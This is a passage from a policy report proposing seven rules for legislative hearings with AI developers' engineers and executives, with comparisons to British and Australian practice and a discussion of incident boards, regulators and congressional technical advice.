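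A committee chair could not keep such a promise either. He cannot stop another member from asking the engineer whose fault it was, and the next majority may publish an interview that he agreed to keep private. He also cannot bind a prosecutor or an attorney general who is suing the engineer's employer. The engineer will therefore probably be more careful with a committee's lawyer than with an accident investigator, even if both ask the same question.

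## Witness rules adapted to AI developers

A committee can decide in advance which questions an engineer must answer, though its chair cannot promise that nobody will blame her. Britain and Australia set such limits for civil servants by leaving policy questions to ministers. This arrangement must be changed to work for AI developers, because nobody at a company holds a position equivalent to a minister's.

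### An executive is not a minister

British ministers almost always sit in Parliament and have to answer questions there, and the House of Commons can bring down their government. When an official says that a question is for the minister, the committee knows whom to ask. The chief executive of an AI developer answers to a board and investors. Legislators cannot dismiss him, and he can decline their invitations, as Sam Altman did in both Washington and Sydney. If an engineer had told Senator Hawley's subcommittee that a question was for Altman, he would not have been there to answer it.

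The engineer also has less reason than a civil servant to keep her opinions to herself, because she has no duty of political impartiality. It is still unfair to make her defend someone else's decision, and she may know too little about it to be useful. Those are good reasons to let her refer a question to someone else, but not to forbid members to ask it.

Some British officials are in a position closer to hers. The Cabinet Office guidance covers departments that no minister heads. Their officials account to committees for their own decisions, while a minister elsewhere normally answers for policy. Senior responsible owners, who run major projects, also have a published letter that sets out what they answer for. An AI developer's safety framework can partly serve the same purpose. Under OpenAI's, for example, the chief executive or a delegate makes the release decision.

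A committee can therefore often identify the accountable executive, but the framework does not oblige that person to appear. The engineer's right to refer questions to the executive makes sense only if the executive attends too. If he refuses, the committee shouldn't make the engineer answer for him. It could take her evidence in a transcribed interview, publish it with a list of the questions she referred, and seek a subpoena for the executive, so that the company would gain little by keeping him away.

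### Seven draft rules

The rules below are this report's own synthesis, and no legislature has adopted them as a set.

1. The committee names the safety decision or incident it is examining, lists its topics and describes the knowledge it needs.
2. The company sends a member of its technical staff who has that knowledge first-hand, together with the accountable executive. Both attend on the same day.
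3. The technical witness answers questions about events, methods, results and the advice she gave. She may refer questions about company policy or the law to the executive, who answers them at the same hearing.
4. A witness who declines to answer states the ground, the harm she expects, and whether a closed session would prevent it. The committee then decides.
5. The company hands over the relevant records at least three weeks before the hearing. Committee staff read them and then interview the technical witness in private.
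6. A witness corrects a material error within 14 days of discovering it. The committee publishes the correction beside the original answer.
7. Before the hearing, the company promises in writing not to enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement terms over the witness's evidence, and not to punish her for giving it.

| Rule | Adapted from | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subject | Rule 30(b)(6), on companies as witnesses in US civil lawsuits | The committee describes the knowledge it needs, so the company can no longer brief whomever it likes |
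| 2. Two witnesses | The British practice under which an accounting officer may support a project owner at a hearing | The senior person has to attend, because no minister will answer later |
| 3. Referral | Paragraph 16 of the Australian Senate's resolution, and the British exception for project owners' advice | Members may ask about policy, and the witness chooses whether to refer the question |
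| 4. Refusals | The Australian Senate's 2009 order on public interest immunity | The company explains the harm instead of a minister |
| 5. Records | Accident investigations and British public inquiries | The committee asks about one decision, because it lacks the staff for a full investigation |
| 6. Corrections | The Cabinet Office's instruction to report factual errors "at the earliest opportunity" | The witness gets a fixed deadline |
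| 7. Protection | The Cabinet Office's ban on disciplining officials for their evidence | The company has to make a promise, because government guidance does not bind it |

### Getting the right two people to attend

Under rule 1, a company knows the topics three weeks ahead, so its witness has no excuse for arriving unprepared. Members may dislike the rule because the company can also rehearse, but surprise does little to help them learn how a test worked. Members could still ask about other topics, and "I don't know" would be a fair answer to those questions.

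The accountable executive under rule 2 is whoever had authority over the particular decision. This answers the objection chief executives will raise, that they can't fly to every parliament that wants to see them. In Sydney, the decision was to wait until 10 September before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Pearlman wrote that Jason Kwon's seniority signalled that OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, and that Altman would have attracted more coverage. But a committee can't learn who decided to wait from a witness's seniority or fame. Under rule 2 it would have asked for the person who made that decision and for an engineer who had traced the breach. Anthropic came closer to this by pairing its head of safeguards with a former ambassador, though an envoy is unlikely to have authority over safety decisions.

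An engineer may soften her answers in front of an executive who can affect her career. The rule therefore requires the two witnesses to attend on the same day but not to sit at the same table, and the private interview under rule 5 takes place without the executive. If her public answers are much milder than her private ones, members can ask why. This will not help an engineer who is too frightened to speak even in private.

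A company might also send an executive with an impressive title but no power to stop a release. If its safety framework doesn't name who has that power, a committee would struggle to prove that the executive lacks it. Since 2016, British law has required banks to give their regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. A law on AI developers could require a similar statement of who is responsible for each major safety decision.

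The risk with Rule 3 is that anything awkward gets labelled "policy". British committees have had this problem with officials. Barlow's *Changing the relationship between the civil service and Parliamentary committees could improve accountability* reports that committee chairs interviewed by the Institute for Government, a think tank, complained that officials stuck tightly to the minister's line even when the committee only wanted to know why a project had failed in practice. Chairs have an interest in blaming their witnesses, but the complaint fits the incentives officials face.

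The rule reduces this risk because the executive has to answer a referred question the same day, while the member still remembers asking it. The committee's chair should also decide what counts as policy. Whether a model was below a danger threshold is not a policy question if the witness helped make that judgement, so she would have to answer it.

### Refusals, records and corrections

Explaining the harm under rule 4 could reveal the secret. For example, a witness who says that naming a product would lead hackers to an unfixed flaw reveals that the flaw exists. Witnesses should be able to give a general reason in public and the details in private to the chair and the senior minority member, with a technical adviser present. An American witness who invokes the Fifth Amendment would not have to explain the harm.

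For rule 5, the committee needs a list of records to request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. These would show what an agent did, but to examine a safety decision, the committee also needs the reports and messages the decision-maker received.

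A company could respond to a records request by sending half a million pages, or nothing until the day before the hearing. Requesting a short list of records about one decision makes the first tactic harder to justify. If the records are late, the committee can hold the hearing anyway and begin by asking the executive where they are. The committee would be less prepared, but the executive would have to explain the delay in public.

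Lawyers might use corrections under Rule 6 to rewrite inconvenient answers, so the original answer stays in the transcript, and the witness has to say what was wrong and how she found out. A correction would not excuse a deliberate lie.

The rule should also cover answers that were right when the witness gave them but later turn out to be wrong. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, while the company was still searching its records. Information Age quotes him as saying that "if we find more we will obviously adjust our approach". Rule 6 would have required him to tell the committee about any further incidents, which he did not promise to do. The duty would end when the committee published its final report, since a witness can't be expected to follow the subject for the rest of her career.

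### The promise not to retaliate

The promise in rule 7 is worth having because it sets out what the witness may discuss, gives her lawyer a document to rely on, and makes a later dismissal more embarrassing for the company. But a company can formally keep the promise and still dismiss her six months later for some other stated reason. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether that reason is genuine, as the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers showed. A committee should get the promise before the hearing, when the company still wants the committee's goodwill. House Democrats asked Altman for a similar promise only after the dismissals.

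The waiver would cover only an engineer's evidence to the committee, and rule 4 would still let her or the company ask to discuss a trade secret in closed session. These limits may reassure a company that fears the waiver would let her give away its training methods on television.

### A release against advice

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can work on computer networks without supervision. Its safety framework requires "effective" monitoring for misuse but gives no figure. The safety lead's team stages 20 attacks, and the monitoring catches 14 of them. On 3 March she writes to the responsible executive that six misses are too many and asks for six weeks to improve the monitoring. He approves the release on 10 March. On 2 April criminals use the model to shut down the appointment systems of 14 clinics for four days. A committee calls both of them to testify.

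| Question | What the safety lead must answer | What the executive must answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the test find? | The score, how her team staged the attacks, and which ones the monitoring missed | What he knew about the results by 10 March |
| What was the advice? | That she asked for six weeks, and why | Whether he read her message and whom else he consulted |
| Was the monitoring "effective"? | Why she thought it was not | What standard he applied, and why |
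| Why did the company release the model? | What she saw or heard; she may refer the rest | His reasons, including commercial ones |
| Did the monitoring catch the real attack? | When the alert appeared and who responded, if she knows | What the company did once he heard |
| Should the law require a delay in such cases? | Nothing, if she refers the question | The company's position |

The safety lead has to disclose her advice, but she can decline to say whether her boss was wrong. The difference matters to her, though it may seem artificial because anybody who hears that she asked for six weeks can guess what she thinks. She is reporting a message she sent in March, so nobody can accuse her of having doubts only after the clinics closed.

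The executive may have a reasonable defence. Perhaps the model also helped hospitals find flaws in their own systems, which a delay would have left open for longer. Perhaps the safety lead had asked for a delay before each of the last five releases, and nothing had gone wrong after any of them. Members should ask her about those requests too. Five releases without incident would not prove her warnings wrong, since a real danger may not cause harm every time, but they would help explain why the executive gave the sixth warning less weight.

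The attack also doesn't prove that the delay would have helped. If the criminals used a method that the monitoring could already detect, and the alert sat unread over a weekend, six more weeks of work on detection might have changed nothing. If they used one of the six methods it missed, engineers could run the improved monitoring on the records of the attack and see whether it would have raised an alarm. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face breach and, Constantin reports, claimed that new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A committee should treat such results with some caution, because engineers who already know about an attack can tailor a monitor to it.

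The company's lawyer may object that the message of 3 March is privileged because the safety lead sent him a copy. Copying in a lawyer does not turn a safety recommendation into legal advice. Under rule 4, the lawyer would have to identify the part that requested or contained legal advice, and the committee could read the rest.

In the United States, the executive might invoke the Fifth Amendment, leaving the questions the safety lead had referred to him unanswered. The committee could then call a board member who had reviewed the release, or another executive who had been consulted. It could not make the safety lead answer in his place without breaking the bargain that persuaded her to speak.

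### Coached witnesses and unwritten warnings

A company that knows the rules in advance could prepare a safe spokesman, perhaps a calm former engineer who has spent the past two years giving conference talks. Rule 2 guards against this by requiring first-hand knowledge, which is fairly easy to check. The records should show who ran the tests, and committee staff can ask the proposed witness in the private interview when he last read the logs himself. The committee can also call any colleague he has to consult for an answer.

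A company can still coach an engineer who ran the tests. Some preparation is useful, and the Cabinet Office tells departments to consider training and briefing officials who have not given evidence before. Members can ask the engineer how she prepared, who was present, and whether anyone suggested changes to her answers. They could also compare her evidence with a former employee's. These checks won't expose every well-rehearsed half-truth, but they would expose more than the present arrangement, under which the company often sends its head of policy.

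Legislators are partly to blame when companies send safe spokesmen instead of engineers. One official told the Institute for Government that committees' questioning was "haphazard", and Barlow reports a wider perception that hearings resembled a "bear-pit". A company that expects its engineer to face insults has a decent reason to send someone better able to handle them. The chair therefore has to keep members roughly to the topics that the committee listed under rule 1, although no rule can stop them from asking questions to get on the evening news.

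The objection about unwritten warnings is more serious. If a safety lead's advice may end up before a committee, her company's lawyers may tell her to give it by phone next time. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would give them another reason to do so. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. A written warning that "this model can break into hospitals" would give prosecutors strong evidence that the developer knew.

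But the words "had reason to know" also limit the benefit of keeping quiet. A company that ran the tests but avoided writing down the conclusion might still be liable, and it would have no record that it took the danger seriously. The safety lead has her own reason to write the message, which is her best protection if the company later blames her for the release.

A better answer would be to make the record compulsory. When a British minister overrules an accounting officer on spending, the minister has to give a written direction. A law could similarly require the executive to sign a short statement, with the safety lead's advice attached, whenever he releases a model against that advice. The safety lead would no longer have to choose between putting her concerns in writing and staying silent, and the executive would have to think about how his reasons would look later. Staff would probably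 still share some frank views by telephone instead of in writing. A committee could limit this by leaving junior employees' names out of what it publishes.

### An investigation board

An independent board could avoid some of these problems because its members would not be trying to impress voters. The case for one comes mostly from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's AI incident reporting system by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. It adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

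Members of Congress have proposed two such boards. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could issue subpoenas and would publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

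Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would create a board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to review major cyber incidents. The board would have no enforcement power and would not assign liability. Its members would need a majority vote to open a case, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that they would have to publish their criteria for choosing cases.

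Markey's board looks more independent. If an AI agent broke into a federal network that CISA was supposed to help protect, a board inside CISA would have to examine CISA itself. Such an arrangement can also be fragile. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and the board published a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024 although it had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members, partway through an inquiry into Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

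Both bills deal with cyber incidents, so it is unclear whether either board would investigate a company that released a model with dangerous biological knowledge. A board would also not address the questions that matter most to legislators, such as whether the executive's reasons were good enough and whether the law should change. But it could establish when the alert appeared and who saw it, so that a committee could then question the executive without spending its five-minute rounds on the timeline.

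### Regulators and AI security institutes

Regulators can question a developer before anything goes wrong, and they may understand the answers better than legislators do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that authorities have extensive investigative powers under the EU's AI Act. The Act also requires providers of AI systems to investigate serious incidents themselves, but it does not specifically require them to report the results. A regulator might therefore have to ask for findings that the company already has. The scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models can raise concerns, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the panel has no independent power to compel access.

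Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the institute cannot compel disclosure or block a release, and that nobody is required to tell Parliament when a developer refuses it early access. A committee could regularly ask the institute which developers have refused. The institute's experts could also ask a safety lead much better questions than most MPs could, but they have a reason to avoid pressing hard, because the institute needs the company's permission to test its next model.

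In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to require a review of certain AI models before release. Their bill would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to these models, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release a model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

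In the invented case, an NSA reviewer might have noticed the six missed attacks before 10 March, which no committee could have done. But the NSA is secretive, and the public might never learn what it recommended. If the NSA had approved the model, the committee would need to question the agency too. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress had to examine the aviation regulator as well as Boeing, and a regulator with power over AI releases would need the same scrutiny.

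### Who can read the logs?

The draft rules would give a committee records that few of its members or staff could understand, and companies are willing to explain them. Four members of Congress warned in 2023 that gaps in technical expertise gave the corporate sector "an easy opportunity" to take over advising legislators (Office of Representative Mark Takano, 2023). Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* finds that company-sponsored briefings now fill much of that gap, and that Congress cannot match the salaries of the most knowledgeable people.

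From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Half the congressional staff in a 1990 survey called it very useful and none called it useless, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. Congress closed it anyway during a round of spending cuts. The magazine supports reviving the office, so it emphasizes the praise. The OTA's main studies often took more than a year, which was too slow for a committee with a hearing the next month.

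A bill of 29 October 2026 would revive the office in a more suitable form. Committees and individual members could ask it for technical help without approval from its governing board, and it would have to respond within 14 days. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, it could also appoint scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. Those safeguards would have to be strict enough to prevent an engineer on leave from Anthropic from helping to question OpenAI or, especially, Anthropic itself.

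Earlier versions of the bill failed, and this one had about two months to pass. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specified no funding, although the most recent request was for $6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent the same amount on lobbying last year, according to Transformer.

Congress could also strengthen the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. Takano (2024) told a House subcommittee that a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration had found gaps in the help these agencies provided, including in consultative support and shorter reports. The review recommended strengthening both agencies and creating an advisory office. Congress strengthened the agencies but did not create the office.

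Britain has kept a small Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It serves both houses and is best known for short briefings that outside experts review. A four-page briefing on model testing would help MPs understand a safety lead's answers, but it would not help them judge whether her 20 staged attacks were realistic. For that, a select committee can appoint a specialist adviser, often an academic, to help with one inquiry. The adviser can read the records and draft questions but cannot put them to the witness. A House committee in Washington has an advantage because it can let an expert on its staff do the questioning.

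A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, aims to respond to AI incidents faster than any of these offices could. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members have joined. The caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Those contacts may reply quickly, but some will work for the company that caused the incident, and a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

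### What a committee could adopt alone

House committees adopt their own written rules at the start of each Congress, so the committees that form in January 2027 could include several of these terms without a new law. Their rules could not override those of the House, including the five-minute rule. Senate committees could also add these terms to their rules. A British select committee has less freedom to make formal rules but could put most of the terms in its invitations. The Australian Senate already has rules for witnesses and could extend them by resolution.

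| Rule | What a committee could do now | What would need a statute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subject | Put the topics in every invitation | Nothing |
| 2. Two witnesses | Invite both, and order either to attend if they are within reach | A duty on developers to name the accountable executive |
| 3. Referral | Tell the witness that the chair will respect it | Nothing, though a resolution of the chamber would carry more weight |
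| 4. Refusals | Require reasons and rule on them | Nothing |
| 5. Records | Request or order them | A duty to keep logs and to record overruled advice |
| 6. Corrections | Set a deadline and publish the letter | A penalty for failing to correct an error, at least in the United States |
| 7. Protection | Ask for the promise in writing | Reliable compensation for a witness whom the company punishes |

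Rules 1, 4 and 6 are the easiest to start with because they require almost no resources and little cooperation from the company. Rule 3 also requires few resources, but a committee should not offer it until it has secured the executive's attendance. Making the rules voluntary weakens Rule 7 the most. A committee that can't protect an American engineer's job should tell her so before she agrees to appear.

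Having one committee handle these hearings would also help. Otherwise, an engineer could face the same questions from three committees with different rules, and each committee would need its own expert to read the logs. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. AP reports that senators had not decided whether to create a new committee either. If neither chamber creates one, the existing committees could still share transcripts and use the same invitation letter.
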